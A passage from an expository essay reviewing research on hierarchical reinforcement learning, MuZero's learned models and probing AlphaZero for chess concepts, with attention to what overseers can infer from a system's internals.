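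The most informative experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent had no subgoals and chose every joint movement directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. With three-step rewards, it was competitive with the hierarchical agent on every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. So a flat policy could represent and learn most of what the hierarchy had learned. A flat agent training alone had struggled because it rarely gathered useful experience.

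Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method alternated between an agent pursuing the task and an agent trying to reach random goals. Another switched among five agents that all pursued the task, with no goals or higher-level policy. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. The first fell short on AntBlockMaze and the second on AntPush.

The study covers a few designs and did not test whether learned skills transfer to new tasks. But its results make solving a maze weaker evidence that a hierarchical agent found the right stages of the maze. Sticking with almost any behaviour for several steps may be enough to get a robot out of the area where it started.

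### What extra options were doing

Option-critic agents with more options reach the goal faster, which is evidence that they learn useful stages. But adding options also adds separate sub-policies and gives the higher level more to choose from, so the improvement could have several causes. Liu and Jing tested whether stages are the reason.

They tested this by forcing every option to end after each step. An option that lasts only one action can't be a stage, so the improvement should disappear if stages caused it. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal in Four Rooms, with a limit of 1,000, averaged over 350 training runs and five versions of the grid with different amounts of random movement.

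| Number of options | Learned endings | Forced to end at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The improvement is nearly identical in the two columns, and the remaining differences are within the range of chance.

This changes how much weight an overseer should give the doorways. Bacon and colleagues used a grid where a third of moves fail and the only reward is for reaching the goal. When Liu and Jing compared learned and forced endings in that version, learned endings changed the number of steps by about 1% with four options, well within chance. With eight options, agents with learned endings needed about 30% more steps. The agent therefore does at least as well without learned endings, even if a map of where options end looks like a sensible list of subgoals. Doorways are also squares that an agent crosses on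 many journeys, so they may collect more of the updates that raise β, in which case the map partly shows which squares the agent crosses most often.

Learned endings can block exploration. The higher level might try a neglected option if the present one ended, but the termination rule compares current estimates and keeps the present option running. Liu and Jing give an example in which one option always pays 0.5 and a better one pays 1 three times out of four. If the first two tries of the better option both pay 0, which happens one time in 16, the agent stays with the worse option forever. An agent whose options always end would try the better option again.

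Liu and Jing trace the benefit of more options to a fault in the sub-policies that they call *policy necrosis*. Option-critic's original settings multiply each learning signal by 250 before it affects the choice of action. If four actions start out equally likely, a signal of 0.008 in favour of one raises its probability from 25% to about 71%, and a signal of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. The sub-policy then almost never tries anything else in that square, so it can't discover a mistake.

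In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of squares, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of squares where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 3.9% with eight, because the options got stuck in different places. These places overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, so eight options were about as likely to include a working one as six independent options would be.

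If this explanation is right, repairing the sub-policies should make the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them, and continued training both copies. One copy took a random action 10% of the time, so that stuck squares could recover. They then tested both copies without the random actions. (The agents in this experiment were rewarded only for reaching the goal, so the numbers are not comparable with the table above.)

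With a single option, the repair reduced the expected number of steps from 306.7 to 55.4, and it helped in all 350 runs. Eight options without the repair needed 56.4 steps, so one working sub-policy did about as well as eight faulty ones. Adding the repair to the eight-option agent made it slightly worse, at 60.4 steps. A neural-network version behaved similarly in two continuous environments. With one option it needed 977 and 970 steps, and a training method that encourages varied actions reduced these to 207 and 156.

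I find little room left in these experiments for the idea that extra options were useful stages.

These results concern one algorithm in small environments, though, and identifying a stuck square requires knowing the right action in that square. Liu and Jing's theoretical argument also applies only to termination rules trained on reward, so it remains open whether deliberation costs or predictable endings can do better.

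### Long tasks are still hard for many flat methods

The best recent evidence for hierarchy comes from *offline* learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without exploring. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four simulated robotics tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were moving a set of cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

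None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Using networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues put much of the blame on the way errors build up in a value function. Many methods train the value of a state to match the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Any error in the next state's estimate carries over to the current state's, and then to the estimate for the state before it. If each link in this chain adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a state 512 steps from the goal could be wrong by 5.12. If the agent instead adds up 64 steps of actual rewards before using an estimate, the chain has only eight links and the error is 0.08.

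One experiment used a simulated combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the row grew from 256 states to 4,096, the performance of an agent that learned from one step at a time fell faster than that of an agent that used 64-step rewards. The two agents matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much less accurate, especially in states far from the goal. A developer who watched only the training error could easily miss the inaccurate values.

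Multi-step rewards shorten the value function's chain without requiring subgoals, and they helped on many of the robotics tasks. (AlphaZero avoids the chain altogether by training its value function on the final results of games.) But shortening the chain was not always enough. Even with perfect values, a flat policy has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal. A hierarchical policy can split this into choosing a nearby subgoal and reaching it, and on the cube tasks it was hard to achieve any success without that split.

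Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens both. It proposes several subgoals resembling states in the recordings, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a lower-level policy to reach it. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all.

The agents did no exploration, so these gains came from subgoals making the learning itself easier, much as subgoals protected search from a noisy value function. But SHARSA's subgoals are states a fixed number of steps ahead, so, like the boards in subgoal search, they need not mean anything to a person.

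### Putting the hierarchy's benefit into one policy

In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) asked what hierarchical policies trained offline gain from subgoals and whether a flat policy could gain the same benefits. They found two advantages of training on nearby goals.

The first advantage of nearby subgoals is a clearer signal about which action is better. Suppose reaching a goal immediately is worth 1, and that value shrinks by 1% for every step of delay. Saving one step is then worth about 0.009 if the goal is 10 steps away, but only about 0.00007 if it is 500 steps away. Small errors in the value function can hide a difference as small as the second. The second advantage is that recordings contain many good examples of reaching nearby states but few of reaching any particular distant one.

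The clearer signal helped, but by itself it did not match HIQL, a leading hierarchical method. In a large maze, a standard flat method succeeded 16% of the time, a flat policy that judged actions by their progress towards subgoals reached 55%, and HIQL reached 90%.

Zhou and Kao's method, *policy bootstrapping*, captures both advantages in three stages of training:

1. Train a value function that estimates how close each state is to any given goal.
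2. Train a sub-policy on nearby goals only.
3. Train a flat policy for distant goals to imitate what the sub-policy would do for a nearby waypoint.

The waypoints are states that the recordings actually reached a little later, so the system doesn't need to generate subgoals. Most of them lead nowhere useful for a particular goal, so the third stage gives each waypoint w the weight

exp(c · [V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

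where s is the current state, g is the final goal, V is the value function and c controls how selective the training is. If c is 1, a waypoint that raises the value by 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one that lowers it by 1. The flat policy also learns directly from the value function.

In the giant maze for the four-legged robot, the flat policy succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 65% for HIQL. In the giant humanoid maze, where a task can take 3,000 steps, it succeeded 35% of the time and HIQL 12%. But when the four-legged robot had to navigate the giant maze from camera images, the flat policy succeeded only 10% of the time, while a different flat method reached 47%.

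The finished policy takes in the state and the final goal and outputs an action. Subgoals shaped its training, and an overseer could inspect them in the training data, but the policy does not output any while the robot is running. The network may still represent something like them internally.

### Imposed and discovered subgoals

Whether people can read a subgoal depends heavily on who chose its form. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, the goals were x, y coordinates relative to the robot, so an overseer could read "two metres east" and check whether the robot went there. Training determined which coordinates the robot aimed for, but the researchers had decided that goals would be coordinates, to simplify the comparison.

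When training also determines the form of the subgoals, the results are mixed. Klissarov and colleagues describe FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system whose goals are directions in a representation that the network learns. When printed, each goal is a list of numbers. Director, a later system, can decode its goals into images. An image is much better for an overseer, but an image of a room doesn't show whether the system is aiming for the open door or the object on the floor.

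Other methods reward a system for learning skills that a classifier can tell apart by the states they visit. This guarantees that the skills differ, and an overseer can watch each one, but they need not correspond to anything a person would name. Option-critic's doorways are encouraging because training discovered them and people can recognize them, but forcing the options to end shows that performance did not depend on them.

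### What an overseer can conclude from a hierarchy

A developer might offer a hierarchical architecture as a safety feature, arguing that the system works in stages and people can check each one. Good performance is not evidence for this argument, because it may come from exploration, shorter chains of value estimates, or redundant sub-policies that compensate for each other's faults.

Dividing the review along the system's own boundaries could even mislead an overseer. Each of Liu and Jing's eight options is wrong in more than half the grid, so an overseer who reviewed them one at a time might reject a system that usually reaches the goal. Even if every option in a system were sound, the overseer could miss a higher level that picks the wrong one. In the eight-option agents, the higher level chose a stuck option in 43% of squares even though a working one was available.

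A component that an overseer finds in a system's internals, such as "option 4" or "goal vector", may also have no stable meaning. The overseer can test this by intervening, for example by ending the option early or replacing the subgoal.

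## What learned abstractions keep and what they discard

An abstraction treats things that differ as the same. *State abstraction* treats different situations as one, as when a driver plans a route without considering the colour of other cars. *Temporal abstraction* treats a sequence of actions as one, so the option "leave this room" covers every step to the door. Both reduce the computation needed for planning by discarding detail, so an overseer who reads a system's internals can find only the detail that remains.

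The information a learned abstraction keeps depends largely on what the system learned to predict. A system that learns to predict rewards can ignore anything that doesn't affect them, whereas one that predicts the actions of someone pursuing a goal will usually do better if it represents the goal.

### A model that only has to get the values right

In reinforcement learning, a *model* is a learned approximation of the environment that predicts the reward and next state from a given state and action. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) work out how much a model can leave out and still be good enough for planning.

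They start from the value of a policy π, which is the average total reward from following π, with later rewards counting for less:

v_π(s) = average of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every policy π in Π and every state s

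where ṽ_π is the value calculated inside the model. The condition does not mention the next state, so the model may be wrong about where an action leads as long as the totals come out right.

Suppose a delivery robot has four states: the start, a left corridor, a right corridor and the exit. From the start it can go left or right. Both corridors lead to the exit, and reaching the exit earns a reward of 1. A vase stands in the left corridor, and the robot always knocks it over on the way through. Let γ be 0.9. We can compare the real building with a model that merges the two corridors into a single state, "corridor".

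| State | True value | Value in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Right corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 |

The start has a value of 0.9 × 1 whichever way the robot goes, so the merged model gives the right values for every policy. A person would distinguish the corridors because one route ends with a broken vase.

Grimm and colleagues call this condition "proper" value equivalence because it tests a model only on value functions, meaning functions that give the value of some policy. An older, stricter version allows any function that gives each state a number, and the model must correctly predict the reward plus γ times that number one step later. If the function is 1 in the left corridor and 0 everywhere else, then in the real building going left scores 0.9 and going right scores 0. The merged model can't give different scores for the two,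 so it fails. This function tracks whether the vase will break, which an overseer would want to know but which proper value equivalence never requires a model to predict. Only a perfect copy of the environment can pass the stricter test for all policies and all functions.

The merger doesn't hurt the robot's performance as long as the reward stays the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any model that is value equivalent for all policies is also the best policy in the real environment. But if designers later add a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, going left is worth 0.45 and going right is still worth 0.9, while the merged model still assigns both a value of 0.9. More planning inside that model can't reveal the difference.

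Under the theory, a model can drop only information that has no effect on reward. In the Sokoban level with the blocked corridor, a model could ignore the colours of the boxes but not the blockage, since the blockage changes which pushes solve the level. It also could not merge all boards that are ten pushes from a solution, because a push that helps on one may lose the level on another. The theory does not require the model to represent the blockage as a single feature that a person could find.

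### How MuZero plans without drawing the board

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each simulated move. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model, which has three parts:

- An encoder turns the current observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers.
- A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
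- A prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value.

To look two moves ahead, MuZero encodes the board once, applies the dynamics network twice, and gets a value from the prediction network. The search otherwise works much like AlphaZero's, with priors, running averages and visit counts.

Training takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first observation, and runs the dynamics network on the actions that followed, usually for five or ten steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, and the predicted policy with the share of visits each action received in the search. It compares the predicted value with the result of the game or, in video games, with the next few rewards plus a later value estimate. Training does not penalize a latent state that fails to depict the board. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this training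 reduces an upper bound on how far the model departs from value equivalence.

This makes MuZero's search tree harder to read than AlphaZero's. An overseer can print AlphaZero's tree as boards with scores, but MuZero's tree has lists of numbers in place of the boards, and even which position a score belongs to may be unclear.

### How good MuZero's model is

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on two control tasks. In one, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and its position and speed are the whole state. The latent states had only four or eight numbers, so the researchers could plot them. The encoder had largely recovered the grid of positions and speeds, though it wasn't trained to. It had also warped the grid, moving states with similar values closer together and pulling apart states that look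 alike but are many steps from each other.

The researchers then traced one successful run in two ways. They encoded every real observation, and then encoded only the first and let the dynamics network predict the rest. The predicted path ran through a different region of the latent space, although the two paths should have matched. This happened repeatedly because the training loss does not penalize differences between them.

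The predictions were useful despite the drift. When de Vries and colleagues showed the agents the real state only once every 10 steps, all the agents still solved MountainCar. The predicted states apparently held the information the agents needed, but in a different encoding. A probe trained to read encoded real positions may therefore misread predicted ones, which the search uses for planning.

Penalizing the distance between the two paths brought them closer together. The penalty sped up learning on MountainCar but not on CartPole, the other task. One agent trained with the penalty kept solving MountainCar for up to 200 steps without a real observation, but this result comes from a single run.

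A more basic test is whether the model predicts values accurately. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a simplified Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy and the sequence was no longer than those used in training. So MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

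The model's errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. In CartPole, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions, and in the other two environments they tried every sequence of four. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

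This limits what planning can achieve. To test the model on its own, the researchers replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They then removed the policy prior, so that it no longer guided the search. In Lunar Lander and Breakout the search failed completely, and in CartPole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the prior restored, planning beat the policy alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

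MuZero nevertheless plays board games at a superhuman level. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied why in two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained each agent together with a *decoder*, a network that turns latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished much sooner.

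A learned model's values can stay accurate even when its decoded boards are unclear. One Gomoku search tree included moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game was won, because the learned model has no rule against them. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the values still gave the right winner. In a larger test, the values stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end of the game.

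The search also averages the model's errors. If the model overrates one position by 0.3 and underrates the next two by 0.2 and 0.1, the average error is zero. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 predicted positions gave much smaller errors than relying on one. In Pong, averaging didn't help because the errors tended to go in the same direction, but they stayed within a narrow range. Averaging doesn't make up for every model's errors. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

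These results are consistent with each other if MuZero's model is reliable mainly near the agent's usual behaviour. In that case, the model is worst suited to predicting what would happen if the system did something unusual, which an overseer might hope to use it for.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

A different kind of training produced abstractions that people could use. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict an agent's next action. The training data contained observations and actions, but no rewards or labels for what the agent was trying to do.

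The agents moved around a grid or, in a harder version, controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Each task was to visit coloured squares in a given order while avoiding the other colours. In the grid, a subgoal was a pair of colours to visit one after the other. Each training task was a sequence of three subgoals from a set of four, and the test task had six subgoals. For the robot, a subgoal was a single colour, and the training tasks had three subgoals while the test task had four. In both environments, the training tasks included none of the test task's transitions between subgoals.

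The researchers first used linear probes to look for the current subgoal in the grid network's activations. Accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. An agent's first few steps are often consistent with several destinations, which lowers the average. As the agent got further along its route, the probe assigned more probability to the correct destination.

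They then tested whether they could steer the network by changing its activations. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + U·e

The original network stayed frozen. Because the calculation is linear, the matrix can't do much planning, and the network has to do most of the computation that turns "go to blue" into joint movements. When the researchers switched on the right matrices in the right order, the network completed the longer test tasks at a high rate. Probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers almost to the output, but steering worked best at the middle layers, so a layer where a concept is easy to read is not necessarily a good place to change it.

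### Finding the subgoals without labels

So far the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels. Next they trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to produce the matrices without them. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, which a small decoder can turn into a matrix, and a gate β decides how much of the proposal to use:

z_now = β·z̃ + (1 − β)·z_before

The metacontroller keeps its current code if β is 0 and switches to the new one if β is 1, so the gate works like the termination rule of an option. The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen network predict actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carried. During training it had access to the whole recording, including later events, because an agent heading for red may at first seem to be heading for green.

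The gate learned to stay near 0 for long stretches and jump to near 1, although training did not explicitly penalize switching. The jumps coincided almost perfectly with the agent's changes of subgoal.

The researchers collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular colour, then injected them partway through runs in new layouts. This raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. These results are evidence that the network contains steerable subgoals, but most attempts still failed, so the codes are not yet a dependable way to control it. The codes came from noisy sampling, which probably weakened the effect.

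They were useful for learning the test task. Random sampling from the original network solved it about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to get started. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a policy to choose codes, an approach they call *internal reinforcement learning*. The policy makes a choice only when the gate opens, and the frozen network carries it out. If each choice picked one of four subgoals, six choices would allow only 4,096 sequences, few enough to find the right one by trial and error. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate, while none of the comparison methods succeeded within a million episodes.

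One comparison forced the metacontroller to switch at every step. Its success rate started fairly high but could not improve. This is better evidence that lasting stages helped than the option-critic result, where forcing options to end at every step had made almost no difference.

### Where the subgoals came from

The subgoals the network learned were already in its training data. The designers built every task from them, and the agents in the recordings pursued them one at a time. In the grid, a program calculated the shortest route to the next colour. The robot's trainer gave it a direction to follow at every square and rewarded it for moving that way. To predict such an agent's actions, a network has to infer the agent's destination, because that determines the next step.

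Kobayashi and colleagues have good evidence that the main network learned the stages from the recordings, and that the metacontroller did not impose them, even though its gate makes it easy to divide a recording into segments. The stages appeared when the main network was fully trained and frozen. When they trained the metacontroller and the main network together, with the same gate, the gate usually switched once at the beginning and never again, and internal reinforcement learning then failed.

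The experiment therefore shows that predicting goal-directed behaviour can produce readable subgoals that nobody labelled, but not that a system would invent such subgoals if it learned from rewards in a task that nobody had divided into stages.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests that reward can build new procedures but depends on what earlier training provides. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe first trained a network on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The network developed reusable multi-step procedures and solved problems that it had rarely solved before the reward stage, even with far more attempts. This happened only if the first stage had organised the simple steps into procedures that reward could later compress.

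Results from language models are similarly suggestive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that decode an agent's next action with 66% accuracy after it has reasoned. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* reports that a split between high-level planning and low-level execution emerges during reinforcement learning. These models had already learned from text by people who plan in stages, so the results don't show where the structure came from either.

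### What a self-play version would need

A better test would use recordings from a system like AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its own games. Researchers would train a network to predict its moves, freeze the network, and see whether a metacontroller divides the games into stages. AlphaZero's own policy is close to such a network, because it learned to predict the moves its search favoured. Applying the metacontroller directly to that policy would be more informative, since a separate predictor might represent stages that AlphaZero does not.

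Judging the result would be the hardest part. Kobayashi and colleagues could compare the gate with the true subgoals, but nobody has a list of true subgoals for AlphaZero's games. Researchers would instead have to test whether a code has the same effect in many unrelated positions, whether it changes play more than a random disturbance of equal size, and whether a strong player who has studied the code can predict what the system will do. An opponent makes this harder, because a stage would have to persist through replies that interrupt it.

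A failure to find stages would be ambiguous too, because the metacontroller might be bad at finding them. In the original experiment, it worked better as the recordings got closer to optimal play. Running the same method on games played by an agent with planted subgoals would show whether it can detect that kind of stage, and running it on an untrained network would show whether it produces stages where there are none.

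### Which distinctions survive

An overseer can expect the internals of a system trained purely on reward to represent, in some form, whatever affects the reward. Harms that the designers left out of the reward, such as a robot breaking a vase, are the least likely to be represented, so a probe may find no sign of them. These are often the harms an overseer most wants to know about.

Developers can train a system to keep more information. Guei and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero that trains its latent states to retain a picture of the board or screen, and this did not consistently weaken play. Agents with the decoder were somewhat stronger in Go and Gomoku than agents without it, and they scored 4,529 against 3,733 in Ms. Pacman and 359 against 383 in Breakout. But a decoder can fail to show information that the agent uses. In Breakout, it failed to draw the ball even from the current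 frame, although an agent that plays well must be tracking the ball somehow. An overseer who relied on the picture would have concluded that the agent had not kept the ball's position.

Predicting behaviour is a more promising source of usable distinctions, at least when the behaviour comes from agents whose goals people can recognise. An overseer could train a predictor on recordings of an opaque system and look for subgoals in the predictor. That might reveal regularities in what the system does, but the recordings limit what it can reveal about the system's aims. For example, a predictor can't distinguish two Sokoban programs that make the same pushes with different aims.

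## Human and unfamiliar concepts inside AlphaZero

Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in a network that had learned from agents already pursuing them. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess only from games against itself, so any concepts its network shares with human players were not copied from them.

### Probing for chess concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to search for human chess concepts. They defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and "mobility" returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. With these functions, they could label as many positions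 as they wanted.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 of these positions and tested it on others. They trained a separate probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, to see where in the network and when in training a concept became readable.

For concepts with a numerical score, the researchers measured each probe's accuracy by r², the share of the score's variation that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts, they used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Late in AlphaZero's training, the probes predicted many human concepts with high but not perfect accuracy.

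Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used a related method on other groups of human concepts. For each concept, they looked for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. Near the end of the network, these directions ranked unseen positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a set of puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random direction would be right about half the time.

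McGrath and colleagues also trained control probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. An untrained network mixes the board into thousands of new numbers, so a probe that did well on it would do so because it had so many numbers to combine. For many concepts, the probes on the raw board and the untrained network scored low. The probes trained on random labels scored zero.

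Many concepts were hard to read during the first 32,000 or so of the million training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy rose through the first ten or so layers and levelled off in later ones. For threats, however, accuracy rose and later fell during training, while AlphaZero kept getting stronger. The stronger network may evaluate threats in a way that no longer matches Stockfish's formula. An overseer therefore can't assume that a concept readable in one version of a system will still be readable in a better one.

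### What a successful probe establishes

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept in a simple form. The network may still not use that information.

To see which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's value estimate v, McGrath and colleagues fitted

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c lists a position's scores on several concepts, w gives each concept a weight, b is a constant, and tanh maps the result to between −1 and +1. When c contained only piece counts, the weights came close to the piece values beginners learn. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space gained weight first, followed by king safety, mobility and threats.

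The weight for "imbalance", a score for how particular combinations of pieces work together, stayed close to zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last layer before the policy and value outputs separate, so the network apparently made little use of this information in judging positions. A large weight wouldn't prove that the network uses a concept, because the formula only has to match the network's output, which the network may compute in some other way.

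Interventions provide better evidence. When Schut and colleagues strengthened a direction they had found for a strategic theme in AlphaZero's activations, its policy solved more puzzles on that theme. More accurate directions produced larger improvements.

A probe can also appear to detect one concept when it is detecting another that correlates with it. Suppose the side with more space also has the more mobile pieces in 90% of positions. A probe for space could then be right 90% of the time by detecting only mobility. Testing it on positions where one side has more space and the other has more mobile pieces would expose this, but researchers would first have to think of mobility as a possible explanation.

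Linear probes are less likely than flexible ones to compute a concept themselves, but they miss any concept the network stores in a form that a weighted sum of its activations cannot recover. A failed linear probe therefore does not establish that AlphaZero does not use the concept.

A probe's errors sometimes come from the label it is trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its score for the position doesn't include them. AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account, which suggests that it looks ahead a little. Later experiments on Leela Chess Zero test for this directly.

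Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, also provided an independent check by comparing games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, that the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main later improvement was in king safety. The fitted weights had changed in the same order.

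### Checking probes against play in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues checked probes against behaviour more systematically. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. They chose nine concepts from guides to the game. One is the *bridge*, two pieces separated by a pair of empty cells, either of which would connect them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

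Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. They also made a control version of each board by shuffling its cells, using the same random rearrangement for every board. A shuffled board contains the same information, but cells that were adjacent no longer are, so a bridge on it has no meaning in Hex. They credited a probe only for accuracy above that of a probe on the shuffled boards.

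The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the program could use every concept of this kind to win, and the probes could also detect these concepts.

The program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. A player should never waste a move on one, but the fully trained program did so in 25% of the tests. Probes for these concepts were also less accurate. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it doesn't change the outcome. This explanation fits the theory of value equivalence.

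The program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Search seems to have found the right replies first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. An overseer who monitored only the network could therefore have missed an ability that the whole program already had.

Passing a behavioural test doesn't prove that the program has the concept. As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, a program could pass all the tests of useful concepts with one general rule, "interrupt a chain that is about to win". They also did not test whether changing the activations to make the program misread a bridge would make it misplay the bridge.

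### Searching for concepts that people lack

All these experiments begin with a list of human concepts, so they can't find a concept that isn't on it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

The researchers first ran two sets of positions through AlphaZero's network, 17,184 from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

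| Part of the network | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19, the last shared layer | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20, in the value output | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21, in the value output | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23, in the policy output | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games produce somewhat more varied activations in layers 19 and 23 than human games do, although the input is no more varied. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play. It is only a hint, because the 412 extra directions in layer 19 aren't 412 concepts. Some directions may have no effect on play, and a concept may combine many directions.

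They then looked for individual concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it rejected. At each step of the two lines, the network produces activations, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the rejected one. The method looks for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

and keeps the entries of v small in total, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would then separate them, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.

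Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, enough for some vector to separate almost any handful of lines by chance. Two filters were meant to remove such chance vectors and those that represent ideas people already have.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on example positions for the concept, then tested it on new examples. Students trained on these examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so some of the benefit was general improvement at chess. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

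The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the error was always smaller with AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. Even these may not be new to people, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get a chance to play it.

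### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without a label or description of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' individual results are reported anonymously.

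| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

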